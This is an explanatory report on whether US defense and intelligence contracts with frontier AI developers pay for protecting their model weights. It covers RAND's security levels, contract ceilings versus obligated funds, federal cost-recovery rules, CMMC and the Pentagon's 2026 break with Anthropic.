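# Defense and intelligence contracts as indirect funding for AI lab security

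## How a defense contract could pay for an AI developer's security

A few private companies, usually called frontier developers or labs, train the most capable AI models, and governments have become their customers. On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may pay up to 200 million dollars under each award but has not promised that amount. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were for building AI agents for military, intelligence and administrative work. The announcement contains nothing about the companies' own security.

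A company that sells to the military has to satisfy security rules. Before a system can handle a given class of government information, officials must accredit it, which means finding that it can handle that information safely. To meet the standard, the company has to spend money on monitoring, protected networks and suitable staff. This raises the question of whether the defense budget already pays to protect the models themselves from theft. If so, the government gets better-protected models just by buying AI, without a dedicated law or program. Otherwise, someone still has to pay for that protection separately.

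### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organization RAND, is the usual reference on protecting them. For the most advanced models, RAND (2024) put the size of the file in the terabytes. The file holds the result of most of the developer's spending. The study cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million, about the maximum value of one of the 2025 defense awards, for Google's Gemini Ultra. Data and years of research into better methods add to those costs.

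A thief who copies the file skips all of that. RAND named only two things the thief would still need. One is computing power to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, with four tokens making about three words). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights themselves.

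Ordinary misuse differs from theft of the weights because the developer keeps the model on its own machines, where it can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor, according to the mid-2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That was a serious lapse, but such access does not by itself give anyone the weights, and the company can revoke it. Nobody can take back a copied weights file, and its new owner can also undo the safety training done before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

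Labs also have other secrets, especially unpublished training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call these "algorithmic insights" in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method helps a rival train its own model more cheaply, but the rival still needs chips, data and time.

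Guarding methods is also different from guarding weights. A lab can gather its weights on a few servers and control every route out, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Thiergart remarked that a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, which shows that such a theft can happen far from the weights. For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave methods their own five-level scale, and thought that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights while staying at level 2 on its methods. A thief can still read some of the methods off stolen weights. For the question about defense contracts, though, the weights are the clearer test, because a security rule for a computer system can cover a file on a server far more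 easily than a conversation.

### Five levels of protection

How much protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND used that idea to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. Each level represents the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably hold off, and has a benchmark listing the minimum measures such a system would need.

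| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures on the list |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, the company's own insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
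| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The last two rows cover the same states and differ in how badly the state wants the file. An SL4 system should survive the kind of operation that a leading state can mount more than a hundred times a year, while an SL5 system should survive most of the handful of operations that the state cares about most. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Besides the financial cost, RAND expected significant losses of productivity and convenience from SL4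 upward, because staff can no longer work freely with the models they are building.

The levels are a way to measure security, but RAND said that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation.

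RAND's security levels include some government standards. SL3 includes the federal rules for contractors' own networks and, in future, the top grade of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's scheme for checking those networks. SL4 includes the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use. SL5 requires protection equivalent to what the government demands for Top Secret intelligence. But each is one item in a list of dozens, so a lab that passes the government's test has met only part of a RAND level, and only for the systems the test covered.

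### Where the developers stand

Labs do not publish their security level, so the public has only estimates. In the most recent, on 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarized the story the next day, including the opinion of Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has looked closely at both labs' security. She told the newspaper that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

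Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The estimate also leaves out Google and xAI, the other two holders of the 2025 awards. But the estimate fits what Anthropic has written about itself. In a risk report of August 2026, which Faisal also described, the company conceded that its security for its more capable models was not good enough. It put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous sources.

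Older estimates were similar. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun on some of SL4 and a few labs were much further behind. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures nearer to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run and limits how much data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware.

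In order of date, the three estimates suggest slow progress toward SL3 and perhaps a halt there. They are weak evidence of a trend, since they came from different people with different access, and Thiergart offered hers as a personal impression. But none of them places a whole company at SL4, where protection against states begins. The leading labs mostly have SL2 practices already, so a contract would be more useful if it paid for the protection they lack, which starts at the upper edge of SL3.

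### When a contract works as a subsidy

Public money subsidizes security if it leads a company to protect something better than it otherwise would have. The asset here is the core weights, meaning the developer's own copies of its most capable models on the systems where it trains, stores and serves them commercially. A defense contract subsidizes the security of these weights if four conditions hold.

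1. The contract pays more than the work costs.
2. Its security requirements add protection.
3. That protection reaches the core weights.
4. The developer would not have bought it anyway.

The simplest condition is that the contract's price must exceed the cost of serving the Defense Department, which includes computing power, engineers and often separate systems. If the price only covers those costs, no money is left for security elsewhere, and if it falls short, investors or other customers are subsidizing the government. The surplus can be profit, or it can come from including a share of the company's general security bill in the price.

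A contract's security requirements can cost a company a lot of money without making its model weights any safer, because the company may be paying for an assessment of controls it already has. Many of the experts RAND interviewed believed that organizations had already put many of the lower-level measures in place. A government standard set at about SL2 would change little at a lab that is close to SL3.

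Whether new protection reaches the core weights depends on where the developer has to install it. RAND distinguished five settings in which a lab must guard a model, namely training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs for itself. A military customer's rules may apply only to the installation that the military uses. They would then protect the government copy, meaning the model on systems run by or for the government, but leave the core weights behind the old defenses. A thief needs only one copy and will take the one that is easiest to steal. Protection that carries over from government work to the core weights is a spillover, and without it the contract does not subsidize the lab's security in the sense used here.

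The hardest thing to judge is what the developer would have done without the contract. Labs have always had a commercial reason to guard their weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, investors valued OpenAI at 852 billion dollars in March 2026 and Anthropic at 380 billion in February, so either could pay for a lot of security without the Defense Department's help. But the same commentary notes that the money from these funding rounds has gone mainly into computing power. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security, Faisal reported, and thinks they could do much more and should be required to. If she is right, a contract could pay for protection that the labs are not buying on their own.

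A subsidy can fail simply because it pays for something the recipient would have bought anyway. Suppose a town pays 500 dollars to every household that installs a burglar alarm, and a family that has already booked the installation claims the money. The family is better off, and the alarm works and protects a house the town wanted to protect. But the subsidy has made the street no safer, because the family would have installed the alarm without it.

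Several of these losses can add up in one contract. Suppose a lab receives 50 million dollars, and serving the customer costs it 40 million before any security requirements. Those requirements cost another 6 million, with 5 million going to a separate government system and 1 million to stronger login keys for the whole company. If the lab had already budgeted for half of the keys, the contract has paid for half a million dollars of extra protection for the core weights, or one percent of the contract's value. The lab could spend the remaining 4 million, its profit, on more security or on more chips.

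## The contracts and the money actually paid

According to public records, the government had legally committed just under $2 million to each company under the four awards of 2025, which became known as $200 million contracts. A lab paid the full $200 million could have plenty left to spend on engineers, guards and locked-down servers after doing the work.

### How the agreements pay out

The Defense Department used other transaction agreements (OTAs) for these awards. Congress has exempted this type of contract from most procurement rules so that agencies can buy prototypes from companies that would otherwise avoid government work. A young AI company can sign one without first building the accounting systems and compliance staff of a traditional defense contractor.

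An OTA has a ceiling, the most the government may pay over the life of the agreement. Officials obligate money to the agreement by legally committing part of a budget that Congress has already passed. They can obligate more later, up to the ceiling, but the company has no claim to money they never obligate.

The 2025 awards are "fixed amount" agreements, in which the two sides normally agree in advance on milestones, such as a working demonstration or a test report, and on a price for each. Officials pay that price when they accept the result, so the lab keeps the difference if the work costs less and bears the loss if it costs more, for example because it needs more computing power than expected. No part of the price is set aside for security unless the parties make a security task one of the milestones.

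Larger sums usually come after the prototype. If the department picked the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, the law lets officials award a production contract without holding another competition. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the daily notice that announced OpenAI's award, also lists a Navy contract worth up to 96 million dollars for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy did not invite other bidders because the contract followed from a prototype, and it committed 30 million dollars immediately.

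For an AI lab, much of the value of a prototype agreement is the chance of a production contract. That chance might persuade a lab to spend more on security early, to be ready for larger orders. Until those orders come, the lab has to find the money for that security elsewhere.

### About one percent of the ceiling

OpenAI won its award on 16 June 2025. Four weeks later the department offered the same terms to three more companies, which the Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists as Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting company, because CDAO named xAI among the winners on the same day. For each of the four awards, the department obligated $1,999,998 from its 2025 research budget and expected the work to end in July 2026.

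The later figures come from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal procurement data.

| Company | Ceiling | Money obligated | Date of the record | End date in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,999 | March 2026 | June 2027 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 | July 2027 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 | July 2027 |
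| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 | July 2027 |

The four obligations add up to just under 8 million dollars, about one percent of the combined ceiling of 800 million. HigherGov's entries for Google, Anthropic and xAI are older than its entry for OpenAI, so the department may have added money to those agreements since. It extended OpenAI's end date by a year and raised the total by one dollar, which looks like a formality.

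On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment to this agreement that made its services available on the military's classified networks. A month later, the publicly reported total for the agreement had barely changed. Either the department was paying for the classified work through another contract, or OpenAI had so far done most of it at its own expense.

Much of the early coverage gave the ceiling too much weight. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* reported the 2 million dollars, but contrasted the award with other large technology contracts, where the government spreads a very large announced total over many years and guarantees only a small part of it. The contrast seemed fair when the work was supposed to finish within about a year. Since then the department has moved OpenAI's end date and committed almost nothing more, so the award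 now looks much like those other contracts. A month after OpenAI's award, when the other three companies won theirs, Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the full 800 million dollars depended on options the government might never use.

The gap between potential and committed money has grown across the federal government. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) compared its reviews of AI contracts from 2022 and 2024. Obligated funds rose from $261 million to $675 million, while the potential value of the contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. Agencies had committed about 74 percent of the potential value in the earlier review and about 15 percent in the later one, compared with one percent for the four labs.

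The sums are small for the companies too. OpenAI claimed annual revenue of 10 billion dollars in June 2025. Even the full ceiling would have equaled only 2 percent of that, and the money actually obligated equaled 0.02 percent.

### Purchases that leave little trace

The government also pays these companies outside the four agreements, and some of those payments are hard to find. The clearest example is a deal between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, the part of the military that attacks and defends computer networks. According to HigherGov, Cyber Command signed a one-year OTA with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and obligated its full value of 3.5 million dollars. This little-known deal committed more money to OpenAI than its better-known agreement among the four.

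The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, called the contract the company's largest public payout from the federal government. He attributed the lack of attention partly to the rules for publishing OTAs. These agreements do not appear on USAspending.gov, the site where most people would look up federal spending. They used to be easy to find in a separate procurement database, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires an account. The data can also be wrong. A security researcher inserted fake one-dollar subcontracts for OpenAI into the official databases to prove it was possible, and they were still there when Poulson wrote.

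Officials can also remove contracts from the public record. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the records of roughly 200 million dollars of AI surveillance contracts had vanished. A defense official defended the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules. The largest contract, worth 142 million dollars, was with a staffing company, not a frontier developer. Still, the deletion shows that a nine-figure AI contract can disappear from the record, and an intelligence agency's order from a lab might never enter it.

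Intelligence agencies are among the labs' customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, lists among the undisputed facts that US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Poulson dates the company's work with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence to late 2023 at the latest. Neither source gives a price. OpenAI may earn less from intelligence agencies. In a press release of 2 March 2026, it wrote that the Defense Department had affirmed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services.

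Sales through other companies are probably the largest gap in the public record. In November 2024, according to R&D World, Anthropic joined with the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to bring Claude into secure government systems. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used special versions called Claude Gov through such partners. OpenAI has a similar route through Microsoft, whose cloud service offers OpenAI's models. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), that service had approval for work at the highest classification level some months before OpenAI's own award. In these cases the government pays the partner, and the partner pays the developer on private terms, so a public record of a Palantir contract does not show how much of the money reaches Anthropic.

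Because of these hidden payments, a lab's total defense income may exceed 2 million dollars, but not all of them support the argument that the contracts act as a subsidy. When a cloud company sells the model, part of the price covers that company's own data centers and security staff, and the developer may receive only a usage fee. In the civilian market, the price can fall to almost nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents.

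### What the labs agreed to do

For more than a year the public knew little about what the four labs had promised in return. In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an account of more than 400 pages of contract papers it had obtained by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. The article describes a relationship that goes well beyond the sale of software.

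The companies agreed to give the department access to their best language models and to help adapt them to intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Their staff were also to comment on the department's AI strategy, run seminars, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of unreleased models. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified meetings. The department could in turn give the companies test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for using AI.

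Most of this work requires highly paid staff. If an engineer at a frontier lab costs 500,000 dollars a year in pay and overheads, which is a cautious guess, 2 million dollars covers four engineers for one year, with nothing left for computing power. A lab probably could not do the listed work for that amount and still have money left to guard its weights. At this price, the companies were probably subsidizing the department in the hope of larger orders.

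The tasks do give a lab new material to protect, such as briefings on military operations, and the government will insist that the lab guard it. But the lab can keep those documents on a small separate system, so a rule about where to store them need not affect the servers that hold its models.

Neither of The Intercept's two reports on the contract documents mentions a clause requiring a company to protect its model weights or settling who pays for cloud computing. That is weak evidence that no such clauses exist, because the government blacked out large parts of the documents. As the work expanded, officials added new deliverables and blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and business confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 lets the company's engineers work alongside military units, including combat commands. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked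 out.

At least one of the released documents may not be a real contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quoted a version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled P00003, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the released documents was marked as a draft, and both sides had signed another document on 6 February that appeared to accept P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, and later wrote that it was not the final version. The matching passage in the next amendment is blacked out.

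The dispute is about how the model should behave, but it also affects what anyone can conclude about security. If the government's own lawyers could not tell at first whether a document was binding, outsiders should be careful about concluding much from a single clause in the released documents.

### The break with Anthropic

The military and its major suppliers had built Anthropic's models deep into their systems by the time the Defense Department fell out with the company, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). According to the District Court's order, the department asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026,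 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that day, and the Treasury removed it within about a week.

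Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the department hours after the break. Google and xAI made their own deals for classified networks. On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the startup Reflection AI, and SpaceX, which had by then merged with xAI. The agreements cover systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for networks that hold classified information. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) gives no prices and says it was unclear which products the agreements include. If the 2025 prototypes have led to larger payments to OpenAI, Google and xAI, the money most likely comes through these agreements.

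Anthropic went to court in March. It had to bring two cases because the department had based the label on two different laws, and the results conflict. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. It found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had no real evidence that the company would sabotage anything.

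The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other case. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the department, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) reported that day in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering its options. The technology trade group CCIA also objected, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that can earn a company the label and leaves other contractors unsure where they stand.

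### How fast the income can vanish

The department had obligated 2 million dollars to Anthropic under the 2025 award, but the company feared losing far more. It told the California court that the full set of measures could remove 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers tied to the department, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The difference gives a rough idea of how much defense-related business the contract records miss, though it also includes possible losses from customers with no military work who might leave because the government had declared the company dangerous. More than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with such worries, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

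Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure, because it was asking a court to stop the harm. Poulson argued that the dispute had cost the company nothing. He cited a *Financial Times* report that its projected yearly revenue had grown from 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to 19 billion in early March 2026. But the later figure dates from within days of the formal designation, before many customers could have left, so it doesn't settle whether the dispute cost Anthropic money. The money obligated under Anthropic's 2025 award was about a hundredth of one percent of that revenue, so losing all of it would barely affect the company's finances.

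Anthropic's direct defense work moved quickly to other suppliers. In early September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of its classified AI use had already moved. Work on Maven, the Palantir system that helps the military pick targets, had moved months earlier. Vincent also reported Michael's view that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made the model, and that the department now wanted several. With several suppliers already connected, the department can replace any one of them more easily than it replaced Anthropic.

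Anthropic's victory in California did not bring the work back. The court had stated that the department was free to choose other suppliers, so even a company that wins every lawsuit can lose the income. Better protection for Anthropic's weights would not have saved the contract. Before March 2026 the department had identified no supply chain risk in the company, and it had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A lab considering a multi-year security project therefore has to assume that this income could be gone in about six months, over a disagreement unrelated to security.

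## How security costs are recovered from a government customer

A lab can recover more or less of its security spending from a defense contract depending on how the contract sets the price. Under some contracts, the government reimburses the lab's actual costs, and accounting rules determine which security costs qualify. Under others, including the four awards of 2025, the government pays an agreed price regardless of what the lab spends.

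### Which costs the government will repay

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, officials can use a fixed price when they know what they want well enough to agree on a fair price at the start. If the work is too vague for that, they may use a cost-reimbursement contract.

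Part 31 of the FAR sets the rules on costs, but they don't apply to every sale. Under the Department of Energy's *Part 31* (2025), a rewritten version of the text, they apply when officials analyze a seller's costs to set a price or when a contract clause calls for them. The government is still rewriting the rest of the FAR. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first proposed rules in June 2026 and expects two more packages, so details may change.

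Under the FAR's *Subpart 31.2* (2026), the government repays a cost only if it is "allowable". An allowable cost must be reasonable, belong to the contract, follow the accounting standards, fit the contract's terms and stay within the limits that the FAR sets for some types of cost.

A cost is reasonable if a prudent person running a competitive business would pay that much. If an official challenges a cost, the company has to prove that it is reasonable. It is unclear whether the cost of protecting a lab against top-priority state operations would pass this test. No competitor has bought that much security, and officials consider whether a cost departs sharply from the company's usual practice. But they also consider the company's responsibilities to its owners, its customers and the public, and a stolen model could hurt all of them.

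Under the rules, whether a cost belongs to a contract is a separate question called allocability. LexBlog, a site for lawyers' commentary, describes it as "strictly an accounting concept" because it concerns who should bear a cost, not whether the spending was wise. A cost is allocable if the company incurred it specifically for the contract, if it benefits both the contract and other work and the company can divide it fairly, or if the business as a whole could not run without it.

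Security costs easily pass most of the tests for an allowable cost under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR has an entry for "plant protection", which covers guards' pay and equipment, depreciation on protective assets, and the cost of complying with military requirements. The entry predates the problem of stolen model weights and does not mention them. Under the FAR, however, an item missing from the list is neither allowed nor forbidden, and officials decide by comparing it with similar items. CyberSheath, a vendor of compliance services, quotes the Defense Department as telling contractors that nothing in these rules makes the cost of its cybersecurity requirements unallowable, if the company incurs the cost properly. The harder problem for a lab is how much of the cost it can assign to the government.

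### Billing one contract directly

A direct cost is one that a company identifies with a single "final cost objective", which according to the National Law Review is generally a contract. If the Defense Department orders a model for a classified network and the lab builds a locked server room that only this project uses, the lab charges the full cost of the room to the contract. If the contract reimburses costs and the cost passes the five tests, the lab recovers all of it.

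If a company bills a contract directly for one kind of cost, it may not also charge that contract a share of similar costs incurred "for the same purpose, in like circumstances" elsewhere in the company. A lab that bills the department directly for the enclave's security monitoring might therefore be unable to charge it for part of the monitoring on the commercial network. The lab could argue that guarding classified work is a different circumstance, and the outcome would depend on the details. But using a separate system can reduce what the government contributes to the lab's other security.

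The government reimburses money spent before the contract only if the company spent it in anticipation of the award and needed to do so to deliver on schedule. A lab that rebuilt its security two years before it had a military customer cannot bill the department for that work. At most, it can charge a share of the yearly depreciation on equipment it still uses.

### Sharing a company-wide cost

Most measures that protect the core weights benefit every customer. A company cannot sensibly bill one customer for stronger login keys for all staff, or for software that blocks large outgoing transfers from the main data centers. It puts such costs into an indirect pool of shared expenses and divides the pool among its contracts and other work.

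To divide it, the accountants choose a base that all the work has in common, such as total cost before shared expenses. Each contract then carries a share of the pool equal to its share of the base. If a security program costs *S* and government work makes up a share *g* of the base, the most the pool can return is

*g* × *S*.

A hypothetical lab spends $4 billion a year, $80 million of it on government contracts, so *g* is 2 percent. It then spends $100 million on better security for the whole company. Spreading this over the $4 billion adds 2.5 cents to each dollar of cost. The government contracts bear 2.5 cents on each of their 80 million dollars, or $2 million. The lab's other customers and its investors have to cover the remaining $98 million.

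The lab can't raise the government's share by leaving its most expensive commercial work, such as training the next model, out of the base. Under the FAR, everything that properly belongs in the base must carry its share of the pool, whether or not the government would accept that item as a cost. Allocating the pool by staff hours would raise *g* above 2 percent if government projects needed many engineers but little computing power. But the base has to reflect who benefits from the spending, and staff hours seem a poor measure of who benefits from protecting model weights.

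The formula gives a maximum because the lab can charge the pool only to contracts whose pricing takes account of its costs. If three quarters of the invented lab's government work were sales at commercial prices, it could charge only half a million dollars of the pool to the government.

For a real lab the share could be far smaller. If *g* were 0.02 percent, as the money obligated under OpenAI's 2025 award would suggest, the lab would recover 20,000 dollars of a 100-million-dollar security program. OpenAI's government income is larger than that one award, but even with a hundred times as much, it would recover only 2 million dollars, the same amount as in the example.

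### Fixed prices, commercial prices and milestones

Under a fixed-price contract, a company can include security costs in its estimate, but it decides how much to spend afterward. Suppose the price is 10 million dollars, based on an estimate that includes 1 million for security. If the company meets the contract's security requirements for 600,000 dollars, it keeps the other 400,000. It therefore has a reason to meet the requirements as cheaply as possible and no reason to exceed them for this customer. Competition also limits how much security a company can include in its price, since a rival that spends less on security can bid lower.

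When a lab sells through a partner such as Palantir at a fixed price, the government may repay the partner's costs. Even then, the partner's cost is the price it paid the lab, regardless of how much of that the lab spent on security.

When the government pays a commercial price, such as a monthly fee per user or a charge per token, security is one of many expenses the lab hopes to cover. If the government buys 2 percent of a lab's tokens at the price everyone pays, and prices cover all of the lab's costs, it contributes about 2 percent of the security bill, the same as under an indirect pool. But that share is a result of the market and not a legal limit. A lab with a product that no one else can match could charge the government more, and a lab competing for market share might recover none of its security costs.

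Commercial buying is also becoming the norm. GAO reports that the president directed agencies in 2025 to buy commercially available products and services as far as practicable, and that the government then changed the FAR to generally require this when possible. Agency officials told GAO that they buy AI as a continuing service. As the government buys more AI commercially, it will less often examine what a lab spends on security or have a way to reimburse it.

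Prototype agreements of the kind used in 2025 are outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so its cost rules apply only if the two sides write them into the deal. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the detailed rules on how large contractors assign costs to their contracts. Because payment is fixed for each milestone, the arrangement works much like a fixed-price contract.

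The FAR bars companies from charging one contract for losses on another, so a lab that loses money on a prototype cannot recover the loss through a later cost-reimbursement contract. The four labs can make up any losses on the 2025 awards only through higher prices or profits on later work.

### Who pays for CMMC

For years, contractors have asked the Department of Defense (DoD) who should pay for complying with its cybersecurity rules. In 2016, it finished a rule requiring contractors to adopt the security standard that most CMMC assessments now check. One company complained that it did not understand how to recover the cost. DoD (2016) answered that it does not develop "cost recovery models" and that companies should consider the expense when they prepare their proposals.

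Companies asked again for help with security costs when the department wrote the CMMC program rule. Some wanted it to pay the costs directly or raise contract prices, and others proposed grants, loans or tax credits. DoD (2024) replied that subsidies were outside the scope of the rule and that the tests for allowable costs had not changed. It wrote that holding sensitive government information brings "a handling cost that needs to be built into each organization's business model," but accepted that CMMC might make its own contracts more expensive. In effect, a company pays for security first and may recover the cost from the taxpayer later if it can get a higher price.

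The one cost the department pays outright is the assessment for the top CMMC level, which its own assessors carry out free of charge. The company still has to pay for the measures they check.

The official cost estimate for CMMC also leaves out much of what a new contractor would spend. For the lower two levels, the department counted only the cost of proving compliance, not the security measures themselves, because contractors handling this information have had to have them since the end of 2017. It applied the same reasoning to companies that had never worked for the military. A commercial AI lab taking its first defense order still has to pay for any missing measures, usually before the contract brings in income, because it needs its CMMC status when the department makes the award.

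The CMMC clause in DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), a rule that took effect that November, does not apply to purchases made up entirely of commercial off-the-shelf items, which are goods that a company sells widely and delivers to the government unchanged. A standard AI product might qualify, in which case the lab would have no CMMC costs to recover and the sale would not improve its security. A version modified for the military, such as Claude Gov, probably would not qualify.

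Where the requirement does apply, its cost depends little on how much government information the company holds. One commenter in 2024 described a firm that received 30 sensitive documents in three years and used them on 10 computers, and argued that so few documents did not justify the expense. DoD answered that protecting one document takes the same measures as protecting many, and that the size and complexity of the assessed network affect the cost. A company can therefore lower the cost by putting the documents on a small separate network and having only that network assessed.

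### Why repayment favors separate systems

If a lab with 2 percent government work spends 100 million dollars on an enclave used only for government contracts, it can charge the full amount directly to those contracts. The government then repays 50 times as much as it would for a company-wide program of the same cost, but the enclave does not protect the lab's core weights.

Officials are unlikely to approve a $100 million enclave for $80 million of work. The table therefore assumes that either a $30 million enclave or the $100 million company-wide upgrade would satisfy the customer. It compares the two under a contract that repays costs and under a fixed price that includes $30 million for security.

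| | Company-wide upgrade (100 million) | Separate enclave (30 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Government repays costs | Government pays 2 million, lab pays 98 million | Government pays 30 million, lab pays nothing |
| Fixed price with 30 million for security | Government pays 30 million, lab pays 70 million | Government pays 30 million, lab pays nothing |

Both contracts give the lab a financial incentive to choose the enclave, but the incentive is stronger under repayment. Under the fixed price, the lab would choose the company-wide upgrade if safer core weights were worth more than 70 million dollars to it. That is the difference in cost between the two systems, so it stays the same even if the price includes nothing for security. Under repayment, safer weights would have to be worth more than 98 million dollars, because the lab would give up a free enclave and recover almost nothing on the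 upgrade.

This is an inference from the accounting rules, and it would not hold for some companies. Nobody has published a lab's accounts showing that repayment drove such a decision.

For a company that sells mostly to the government, the bias nearly disappears. If *g* were 80 percent, the pool would return 80 million of the 100, and a company-wide upgrade would cost the company only 20 million. The cost rules can therefore support security across a traditional defense contractor. The leading AI labs sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so they would recover a much smaller share.

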